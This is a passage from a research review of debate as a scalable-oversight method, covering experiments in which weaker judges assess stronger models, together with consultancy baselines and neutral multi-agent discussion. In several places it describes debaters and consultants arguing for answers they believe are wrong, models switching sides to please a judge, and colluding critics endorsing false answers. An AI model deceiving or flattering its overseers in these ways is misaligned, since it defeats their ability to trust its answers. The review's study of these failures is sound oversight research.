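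The model judge did much worse with consultancy, scoring 54%, close to what it would score by believing every consultant. A model judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5%, so debate recovered a good part of the missing information but far from all of it.

Khan and colleagues also read through the mistaken judgments and found a pattern similar to the one for human debaters. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. They also tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive, which is a separate question.

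### Nine tasks, only some with a hidden source

A person supervising a more capable AI may have the same documents as the AI but be worse at physics, so a judge who can't open a document is a poor model of that person. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore widened the comparison to nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used 128 questions from each task, all with two possible answers.

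In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. One was QuALITY, another used yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third used GPQA, a collection of very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation of the answer as the hidden text. Five tasks had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and GPQA without the explanation. The ninth used college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

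Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. Each consultancy ran twice, with the consultant arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

Judges did better after debate than after consultancy on every kind of task, with or without a hidden article. Debate compared much less favourably with answer-only judging.

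| Judge | Debate against answer-only, article hidden | Debate against answer-only, no article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and answer-only judging did not differ significantly. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges for the tasks without an article, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. On those tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro only slightly or not at all.

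The last column shows that on tasks without an article, two of the four judges would have done best with no help, and consultancy came last for both. For those two, debate beat consultancy because it did less harm. These judges may simply have lacked practice. Developers train and test models mainly on direct questions, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that some training in judging debates would improve the results.

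### Claims on which the judges already had opinions

People are more likely to have views about vaccines than about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They recruited 68 judges from 650 survey respondents. Half the judges held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work.

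GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant. It could cite real web sources, some containing misinformation, but the judges could not consult them. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. Judges also gave a verdict before each session, which serves as an answer-only result for the same person and claim.

Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

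| Judges' prior belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate made mainstream and sceptical judges more accurate by almost the same amount, 6.9 and 7.0 points, measured from their own starting points. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The paper's abstract gives the benefit of debate as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, but these figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, so the gap between them comes almost entirely from the effects of consultancy. The 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant.

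According to the paper's session counts, mainstream judges reached the right verdict in only 34 of 119 sessions (29%) when the consultant was defending the wrong one. Sceptical judges in the same position were right in 52 of 111 (47%). People with mainstream views may have been more inclined to trust an AI that cited sources, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

The researchers did not assign judges to the two procedures at random. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, partly for thoughtful engagement and well-argued explanations. The debate judges were therefore a better group with more practice. Accuracy before the sessions was similar, so the selected judges didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may well have been better at weighing arguments. The selection and extra practice could explain some of the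 ten-point gap.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that avoided the problem of practice by giving each person only one debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.25% to 48.75% after consultancy.

### What the quotations contribute

A debate over a hidden story gives the judge both arguments and pieces of the story, and either could increase accuracy. To separate these effects, Khan and colleagues ran debates in which GPT-4-Turbo debaters could submit only quotations, only arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments that lacked checked quotations. Adding arguments to quotations lowered its accuracy because prose gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. People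 seem to judge similarly, since 81% of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

This fits the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where passages from the story helped but arguments did not. It also resolves most of the apparent conflict between the early failures and the later successes. In the later experiments, judges could see the story only through the debate, so even a few well-chosen sentences were valuable. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story themselves, and the two conditions that differed only in the arguments both included the passages.

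As expected, the benefit of debate shrinks as the judge gains access to the source. In Kenton and colleagues' three tasks with articles, every judge, including Gemma 7B, was most accurate when it read the article itself. Khan and colleagues tested debate on ten standard benchmarks, with the same model as judge and debaters and the same information available to each. Debate was less accurate than the best ordinary prompting method on all of them except TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They also had GPT-4 debate before a weaker judge, Claude 2, and found no improvement. These models are old, and their poor judgment of arguments may partly explain the failure.

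Quotations are also easier to use than reasoning. A judge only has to read a quotation that settles a question about a story, but has to follow a debater's reasoning to see why an answer to a logic problem is wrong. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic problems that their strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly.

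The amount of quoted text can't explain why debate beats consultancy, though. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%). Debate's advantage comes from who chooses the passages. A consultant defending the wrong answer can quote at length and still avoid the decisive sentence, and the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or it doesn't exist. When there is an opponent, the lack of such a quote is evidence that no such sentence exists, because a competent debater would have quoted it.

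If the judge in the museum case has the information sheet, a quotation from it only saves some reading. That could still help a lot with a long contract or a large body of code, and a judge with 90 seconds and a 5,000-word story is in a similar position. But the 2022 experiments suggest that a list of relevant passages would help such a judge at least as much as the speeches.

### Why the consultant is a weak rival

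Michael and colleagues had consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time because they designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the judge has no grounds to trust the expert. The even split also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate between one right and one wrong answer.

It does, however, put a low ceiling on what a trusting judge can score. If wrong consultants count as dishonest, consultancy fixes m in the previous section's adviser model at one half. With q for accuracy with an honest adviser and s for a dishonest one's success rate, as before, the judge's accuracy becomes

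(q + 1 − s) / 2

If a judge believes every consultant, q and s are both 1, so the judge scores exactly 50%. The same judge would score 90% if the consultants were right nine times out of ten.

The results from Rahman and colleagues show how much this choice matters. Judges reached the right verdict in 183 of 218 sessions (84%) when the consultant defended it, but in only 86 of 230 (37%) when the consultant defended the wrong one. Accuracy after debate fell between the two, at 70.1%. The table shows what accuracy after consultancy would have been with other shares of wrong consultants, if judges had remained as accurate with each kind of consultant as they were in these sessions.

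| Consultants defending the wrong verdict | Expected accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 61% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 79% |

Consultancy would have matched debate if about 70% of consultants had been right. This figure is only a rough guide. Judges who knew that consultants were usually right would probably trust them more, which would raise both q and s. Real advisers also tend to be wrong about difficult questions, where the judge is least able to notice, whereas consultants in these experiments were wrong equally often on easy and hard claims.

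Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a likely weak baseline for this reason, and say that a clear win over answer-only judging would be convincing evidence for debate. They also tested consultants who chose their own answers, so the share of wrong answers was no longer fixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that judges do worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant has the wrong answer half the time. Leaving out the condition about wrong answers would make the finding sound much more general than it is.

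With the even split, debate still differs from consultancy because the judge hears both sides and each side can answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates these two differences with a baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants who argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. If each side speaks only once, a double consultancy looks the same to the judge as a debate, and before any training the two procedures gave equal accuracy. Debate gave higher accuracy only after training, which suggests that practice against an opponent taught the models to write more informative speeches.

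Other results also suggest that replies add little when the debaters are untrained. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change in accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, and that the weaker ones got worse after that. Human judges may make better use of replies. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges had ended a quarter of the human debates they got wrong after a single round, before either side could answer the other. But no experiment covered here randomly assigned people to shorter and longer debates over a hidden source.

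If most of the benefit comes from seeing the evidence for both answers, a neutral discussion might provide it too. Two agents with no side to defend could read the story and quote whatever bears on either answer, but none of these experiments tried that. In the closest condition, judges saw the quotations without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues' human judges and Khan and colleagues' model judge both did at least as well this way as with the full debate. But advocates with assigned sides had chosen those quotations, and neutral agents might have stopped looking once they agreed on an answer.

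## Does it matter whether debaters are assigned a side or choose it?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers decided which answer each debater would defend. They could instead let one debater choose an answer and make the other argue against it, or let both choose, in which case the two may agree. These designs differ in what the judge learns before the arguments begin and in how well they test a debater that tries to deceive the judge.

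### What the judge can infer from a side

Suppose a judge has no idea which of two answers is right, and an agent free to choose would pick the right one 80% of the time. If the experimenters assign both sides instead, knowing which answer each agent defends doesn't help the judge, whose accuracy stays at 50%. The prompts in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* don't let the agent reconsider its side. Each one states that the agent has already confirmed which answer it will defend, and the consultant's prompt adds that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

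If one agent chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it, a judge who knows which agent chose can start with 80% confidence in that agent's answer. The opponent's disagreement is no reason to lower this figure, because the opponent had to disagree. A judge who doesn't know which agent chose starts at 50%.

If the agents are each right 80% of the time and choose independently, they are both right on 64% of questions, both wrong on 4%, and in disagreement on the other 32%. When they agree, the judge can be 94% confident in their answer (64/68). When they disagree, their choices don't favor either answer, so only the arguments can help. A judge who accepted every agreed answer and tossed a coin over the rest would be right 80% of the time, no better than by trusting a single agent. The gain comes from knowing which questions need a closer look, and a judge who settled three in four disputes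 correctly would be right 88% of the time.

Two copies of the same model will often make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In the table, each agent's accuracy is fixed at 80%, and the judge settles three out of four disputes.

| Both agents wrong | Agents disagree | Agreed answer is right | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of questions (independent mistakes) | 32% | 94% | 88% |
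| 12% | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| 20% (identical mistakes) | 0% | 80% | 80% |

All of this assumes that agents choose the answer they believe. An agent that wants to mislead the judge can deliberately choose the wrong answer, and a judge who treats that choice as evidence will start out favoring the wrong answer.

### How often judges followed a wrong choice

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, in which a lone consultant chooses which answer to defend, with open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other must oppose it. They reused their existing sessions for both. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then treated the debater defending that answer as the one that had chosen it. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant defended the model's answer. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text,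 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

In open consultancy, judges were as convinced by consultants that had chosen the wrong answer as by those that had chosen the right one (a Youden's J of zero). Their judgments added nothing to the consultant's choice, and they would have scored higher by accepting every answer. In open debate, judges agreed less often with the debater that chose its side. They were slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when that debater was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong.

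Whether the gain in accuracy on wrong choices outweighs the loss on right ones depends on how often the chooser is right. If the chooser is right 88% of the time, each percentage point lost on right choices must be offset by more than seven points gained on wrong ones (88/12). At 84% it takes about five, and at 71% between two and three. This is why open consultancy could still give higher overall accuracy on the tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either procedure, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless put more weight on the wrong choices, because a judge that approves them during training would reinforce the model's errors.

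Reusing old sessions saved resources, but it meant the judges didn't know that anyone had chosen a side, so they could not start out at 80% or 88% as the judge in the example could. The model also didn't choose with a judge in mind, since it was only answering a question.

Judges were about as accurate with a consultant that had chosen the right answer as with one assigned to it, but they caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the consultant's own mistakes fell on harder questions, as real advisers' mistakes tend to.

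### The case for open consultancy

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that researchers should use open consultancy, in which one model chooses an answer and defends it, as the baseline for debate because it resembles how people already use chatbots. In Roger's version, an expert model is trained by picking a side and justifying it to a judge who knows less. The judge rates how likely that side is to be correct, and the rating becomes the expert's reward. After training, the user takes the expert's choice as the answer.

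This should work even with an expert that has hidden aims, if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, because the expert then does best by defending the truth. If false answers are at least as easy to defend, the expert can mislead the user whenever it likes, while ordinary consultancy would leave the user with the odds of a coin toss. Roger replies that anyone who knew they were in that situation should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

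Open consultancy can even beat debate if the judge is erratic. To put invented numbers on Roger's argument, suppose that true arguments score 60 on average for persuasiveness and false ones 55, but that the judge's moods shift each score at random with a standard deviation of 20. When the judge compares one argument of each kind, the true one wins only 57% of the time. An expert that knows the averages but can't predict the moods does best by defending the truth, so it picks the right side every time. An open consultant can also work through a long calculation before picking a side. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to show a calculation that may prove it wrong.

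Khan, whose own experiments had used ordinary consultancy, objected that the example with moods assumes an argument is equally persuasive with and without an opponent. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who heard only one of them might accept it, but a judge who heard both would have to choose between them. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate when the AIs are very capable, but considered it an open empirical question when this begins to matter.

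In a comment under *Open consultancy*, one of the researchers behind the earlier consultancy experiments also defended having consultants argue for right and wrong answers equally often. The researcher wrote that nobody would use such a consultant to get answers, but that the even split is useful for measurement. When consultants are usually right, a judge can do well just by deferring to them, which makes differences between procedures hard to see. The researcher thought open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the agents also choose their answers.

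Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. An even split shows how much information a procedure gives a judge who starts with none. Roger's baseline is better for deciding whether to pay for a debate unit, because it shows whether the unit gives better answers than the model alone. Roger put a 70% probability on trained open consultancy beating debate on QuALITY, and 50% on the difficult science questions of GPQA. Kenton and colleagues trained no consultants, so their results can't test either estimate.

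In a later comment on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes rather than to catch its mistakes. Even this more modest aim fails if the model stops defending what it believes in order to be more convincing.

### Debaters that argue against their own beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested which side models choose to argue when they know something about the judge. They began with 300 questions that have no settled answer, mostly moral dilemmas but also matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took a model's most common answer as its belief.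 They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The researchers admit that this is a fairly weak way to measure belief.

Before each consultancy, and before each debate in which the agents took turns, a model read a description of the judge and chose a side. The researchers wrote these descriptions to clash with the model's belief. For example, one model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but did so much less often without a description. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more without an opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more in debates, so an opponent did not reliably keep models to their beliefs. When an agent picks a side to please the judge, its choice is better evidence of what the judge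 prefers than of which answer is right, so the 80% from the earlier example no longer applies.

The debates had a different judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and not to play the character in the description. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In the debates where both agents spoke at once, each of the four models argued both sides of every question against each of the others. All four had higher Elo ratings, a measure of winning strength from chess, when they defended what they believed. The same pattern appeared in consultancy, whether or not the consultant had chosen its side.

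The researchers then gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without telling it which was which. For all four models, GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to contain more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and leads to longer, more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether anything similar happens in a language model.

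The judge's own opinions could explain why the better-rated arguments lost. When both agents spoke at once, Carro and colleagues collected 24 verdicts per question from different debates, and on average 84.5% favoured the same side. Models trained on similar text probably share many moral views. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' views, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief too, and could win with a weaker argument. This is a guess, because the researchers did not measure the judge's beliefs beforehand. The experiment also can't show whether the verdicts were accurate, since the questions had no right answers.

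With either explanation, the verdict still tends towards what the models already believe, even when the sides are assigned. Suppose both debaters share a belief that is right 80% of the time, and the judge sides with the debater defending it in 70% of debates. The judge is then right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). On the questions where the models are mistaken, which are those where the judge most needs help, the judge is right only 30% of the time because the right answer has the less persuasive advocate.

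### The advantage of speaking second

When debaters take turns, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest argument and also has the last word. Carro and colleagues found that in five of the six pairings of models, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 debates. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debates with turns and debates in which both agents spoke at once.

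These results are compatible because a judge's average accuracy can stay the same even when speaking order decides some cases. For example, a judge might pick the right answer 80% of the time when the debater defending it speaks second and 60% of the time when that debater speaks first. If both orders are equally common, the judge's accuracy is 70%, the same as that of an unbiased judge who is right 70% of the time in either order. Judges may also be more open to the effect on moral questions, because nothing in those questions can settle the dispute.

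Whoever assigns the sides must therefore also choose the speaking order carefully. If the agent attacking the chatbot's answer about the museum always speaks last, the judge will probably reject too many good answers. Randomising the order removes this tendency on average, but each verdict still depends partly on who happens to speak last. Running every debate in both orders is fairer but doubles the number of debates. If both agents speak at once, neither gets to reply last, but one speech still has to come first on the page, and Kenton and colleagues found that judges often favour an answer because of its position, more so in debates than in other procedures.

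### Is a critic that may agree still a debater?

The design in which both agents choose their side led to a dispute in June 2026. In the online post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe proposer-critic experiments in which the critic may agree with the proposer, though neither agent can change sides later. They had earlier tried letting both agents write their own solutions, but dropped this because agents judged only on their own answers had no incentive to engage with each other.

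Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, at Kenton's suggestion, to make the comparison with open consultancy fair and to avoid the "forced false advocacy" that they say handicaps ordinary consultancy. The proposer defends its own answer in both procedures, so any difference should come from the critic. The critic improved the verdicts of some judges but not others.

Julian Michael, whose team had introduced consultancy as a baseline, commented that this didn't sound like adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a set of model calls arranged to help mark answers. Michael granted that open consultancy is in some ways the more realistic baseline, but argued that research on supervising AIs more capable than their judges has to test the adversarial case, or else it is only playing around with such arrangements.

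Elasky and colleagues concede that their design is not adversarial. They intend to train debaters both in a zero-sum game and under a rule of their own. Under this rule, debaters who disagree win or lose as usual, while debaters who agree get nothing if they are right and a penalty if they are wrong. A critic that spots an error therefore does better to object if it expects to win, and a critic that finds no error gains nothing by inventing one that the judge will see through.

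Michael also questioned the scoring, because a judge can raise its macro-F1, the score Elasky and colleagues use, merely by splitting its verdicts more evenly. They replied that, for one pair of models on programming problems, the more even split would raise macro-F1 by about one point, while debate beat consultancy by 14 points. Debate also did better on Youden's J, which an even split can't inflate, wherever they had reported a gain. The gains therefore look real, but this doesn't answer the objection that nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive the judge.

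Some of the post's results support Michael's description. For the same pair of models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, since those a critic gets wrong tend to be hard for a judge too. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge is mostly "rubber stamping" a critic that is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so "scaffolded grader" seems a fair name. A developer may also want this kind of grader if the models are cooperative and the aim is to get more verdicts right.

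### What each design can show about a dishonest debater

When researchers assign both sides, one debater always defends a wrong answer, so they can count how often the honest opponent wins. This is the most direct test of whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the dishonest debater is lying on request, and Kenton and colleagues note that training models to be honest may make them worse at arguing for falsehoods. A model with its own reasons to deceive might also lie only occasionally, on the questions where the judge is weakest.

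If one agent chooses an answer and the other must oppose it, no false answer goes unchallenged. But Kenton and colleagues' experiment could show only how judges deal with honest mistakes, because the chooser always defended the answer it had given when asked directly. To learn about lies, researchers would have to reward an agent for convincing the judge and see whether it starts defending answers it believes are wrong. In the comments on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger called the version of this experiment with a lone consultant the most exciting one to run next.

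A critic that is free to agree offers the least protection. If it shares the proposer's hidden aim, it can endorse a false answer, and the judge hears no objection. In the 80% example, their agreement would make a trusting judge 94% confident in that false answer. The penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer would discourage this, but only where somebody can find out that the answer is wrong. Tests can show that a computer program is wrong, but nobody can check the answers to many of the questions on which a judge needs help.

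*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* deals with the problem by giving no weight to the model's choice of answer. A single model proposes an answer, and the user accepts it only because the answer has passed checks, each of which has a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

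## Does debate beat neutral discussion?

In experiments that ran both procedures, neutral discussion gave more accurate answers than forced opposition, in one case by almost 16 percentage points. Opposition may not fully explain the gap, because the procedures also differed in the number of agents, the number of rounds and how they reached a final answer. Most of the models were small, and they answered questions rather than judging someone else's answers. Discussion did little better than a plain vote among agents that never read each other's work.

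### How the two procedures run

Most neutral discussions between models follow a design from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After one or more of these rounds, the most common answer becomes the final one. No copy has a side to defend and no judge takes part, although Du and colleagues called the method debate.

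In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) made the agents disagree because a model that reviews its own work tends to stick to its first answer even when that answer is wrong. An affirmative agent answers the question. A negative agent has to reject that answer and give a different one, and the two reply to each other in a state of "tit for tat". A judge reads the exchange and decides the final answer.

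Suppose three agents discuss what a £100 coat costs after a shop cuts its price by 20% and then raises the new price by 20%. The answer is £96, but £100 is an easy mistake. Two agents might answer £96 and one £100. The third reads the others' working, notices that the rise is 20% of £80, and switches. If two agents had started with £100, they could have persuaded the third to switch to the wrong answer.

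Under forced opposition, an affirmative agent that correctly answers £96 faces an opponent that has to argue for a different price, and the judge has to recognise that the opponent is wrong. If the affirmative agent answers £100, its opponent may propose £96, but it could also propose another wrong price, such as £80 or £104.

In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate and found 151 distinct designs. The term covers both debate between opposing advocates and neutral discussion. The agents settle the answer among themselves in 52.3% of the designs, and a judge decides in 39.1%. Each design requires about a dozen choices, and papers often don't state them all, so Motger and colleagues consider comparisons across studies unreliable. The useful evidence comes from experiments that run both procedures on the same models and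 questions.

### The largest comparison

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on samples of 500 questions from each of seven text sets and six sets with images. The subjects included mathematics, medicine and science. For neutral discussion, they used Du and colleagues' design with three agents and two rounds. For forced opposition, they used Liang and colleagues' design with two agents and three rounds. They also tested a plain vote, in which the same model answers five times separately and the most common answer wins. The table gives average accuracy on the text questions.

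| Model | One direct answer | Vote among five | Neutral discussion | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

Discussion beat forced opposition with all five models, by 3.4 to 15.7 points. Forced opposition also did worse than a single direct answer from the same model every time, despite using more calls. On the image questions, discussion beat opposition with all five models tested, by 0.6 to 11.8 points.

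Li and colleagues think that weaker models lose more points under opposition because misleading arguments sway them more easily. The trend is only rough, though. GPT-4o-mini had the best single answers in the table but lost 6.1 points under opposition, while Qwen2.5-14B lost only 1.7.

Discussion had a much smaller advantage over the vote. On the text questions, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.3, which could easily be chance for any one model. The advantage was larger on the image questions, at 2.1 to 5.2 points, but mainly because voting with four of the five models did worse there than a single direct answer.

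In a third design in *M3MAD-Bench*, three agents used different methods of reasoning but had no sides to defend. This design beat forced opposition with every model on both kinds of question, and had the highest average of any method on the image questions. This suggests that agents gain more from using different methods than from being told to disagree.

### How much of the gap comes from opposition

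The number of agents probably explains little of the gap. When Li and colleagues tested LLaMA3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, discussion scored 53.4% with two agents and 55.8% with three. Extra rounds made little difference.

The final step may matter more. The discussion ended in a vote, while the opposition ended with a judge built on the same small model as the agents. Some of the results seem to come from the procedure breaking down rather than from persuasive arguments. Qwen2.5-7B solved 75.0% of the MATH problems alone but only 40.6% under forced opposition, and it did just as badly on the other mathematics set. Outside mathematics, it scored about 6 points lower with opposition than with discussion, compared with almost 15 points lower over all seven sets. But the larger Qwen2.5-14B scored slightly higher on MATH with opposition (80.4%) than alone (79.8%).

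The type of question also matters, as a simple model shows. Let a be the probability that the affirmative agent is right. When it is right, its opponent has to defend a wrong answer, and the judge keeps the right one with probability r. When the affirmative agent is wrong, its opponent proposes the right answer with probability c, and the judge then accepts it with probability w. The accuracy of the final answer is

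ar + (1 − a)cw

This is higher than a, the affirmative agent's own accuracy, only if

r > 1 − (1 − a)cw / a

In the table, the judge accepts a correct objection 70% of the time (w = 0.7).

| Affirmative agent's accuracy (a) | Opponent finds the right answer when the affirmative agent is wrong (c) | Right answers the judge must keep (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | more than 77% |
| 60% | 100% | more than 53% |
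| 80% | 50% | more than 91% |
| 80% | 100% | more than 83% |

On an open question such as the price of the coat, c is well below 100% because an opponent forced to disagree can pick another wrong answer. If the question is whether a given answer is correct, as it is for many AI judges, there are only two possible verdicts, so c is 100%. Forced opposition should therefore do less harm in judging than in answering open questions.

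However, the MME image set in *M3MAD-Bench* consists of yes-or-no questions, and opposition did badly there too. InternVL3-8B was right 85.0% of the time alone, 85.2% after discussion and 50.2% after forced opposition, which is about chance. The affirmative agent was usually right, but the judge couldn't tell its answer from its opponent's. This is an extreme case of the loss from assigned sides described in earlier sections. Larger models lost less under forced opposition. InternVL3-14B fell from 76.8% alone to 66.4%, and GPT-4o-mini from 72.6% to 61.8%.

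In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with another small model, Pangu-7B. They also tested a method with no sides and no vote, in which one agent answers and another criticizes and rewrites the answer.

| Test | One direct answer | Neutral discussion | Forced opposition | Criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | 61.7% | 62.1% | 48.4% | 67.8% |
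| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86.9% | 90.3% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.2% | 85.4% | 78.7% | 89.0% |

Criticism and revision did better than discussion and forced opposition on all three tests. On the science questions, it also used much less text than either, while forced opposition used the most of any method. Agents can therefore benefit from criticism without anyone having to oppose a right answer. The critic in this design is allowed to find nothing wrong, just as the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments is allowed to agree.

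Pangu-7B made these gains when it answered without reasoning first. When it could reason at length before answering, discussion added only 1.5 points on the science questions, and criticism and revision lowered its programming score by 4.3 points. Many current models reason this way by default, so they may have less to gain from either method. The researchers did not report results for forced opposition in this mode.

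### Changing only the instruction

A cleaner test of opposition keeps the agents, turns and judge the same and changes only how much the agents are told to disagree. Liang and colleagues tried several levels of this "tit for tat" and got their best results from a moderate one.

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit and colleagues (2024) tested several debate methods, including Liang and colleagues' design with opposing agents. With the usual settings, these methods did not reliably beat simpler ones such as a vote among separate answers. But when the researchers told the agents in the opposing design to agree with each other 90% of the time, it beat every method without debate that they tested on a set of medical exam questions. This instruction turns a debate into something close to a discussion, so the result is fairly direct evidence that forced disagreement lowers accuracy. However, the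 experiments used models from the GPT-3.5 period, and the researchers chose 90% after trying several levels, which tends to overstate how well the best level performs.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, varied the instructions for much newer models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Before each turn, an agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to stress-test every position, or no instruction about tone.

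The instructions strongly affected what the agents wrote. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, 65% to 92% of neutral ones and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies without seeing these reports mostly gave the replies the same ratings. A neutral discussion between these models therefore consists largely of agreement, and a judge who reads it will see few objections.

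In more than 92% of comparisons, an agent's own final answer was the same as its first. Qian also secretly told one agent in a pair to oppose the other's main point. The other agent then changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction, a difference of about four cases in 300.

Opposition therefore seems to be a poor way to change the minds of agents like these, but it could still help a judge by raising objections that wouldn't come up in a friendly exchange. Qian's experiment can't show whether this happens, because it had no judge and its questions had no right answers. It does show that a single instruction is enough to get agents to produce the opposing arguments a judge would need.

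### A judge or a vote as the final step

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compared ways of settling a discussion in which no agent has an assigned side. The agents take turns giving their arguments, an answer and their confidence. In one version, the discussion ends as soon as more than half the agents give the same answer. In another, a judge helps to decide.

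If all the agents agree after one round, their answer stands. Otherwise, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, scores each agent's arguments from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, such as evidence, logical structure and the handling of counter-arguments. Each answer receives the average of its scores. The agents then speak again, and the judge repeats the scoring. If the same answer scores highest both times, it wins. If not, the agents' votes decide. The table gives the results for three agents, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

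| Agents | Questions | Majority vote | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | General knowledge (MMLU) | 60.4% | 67.2% |
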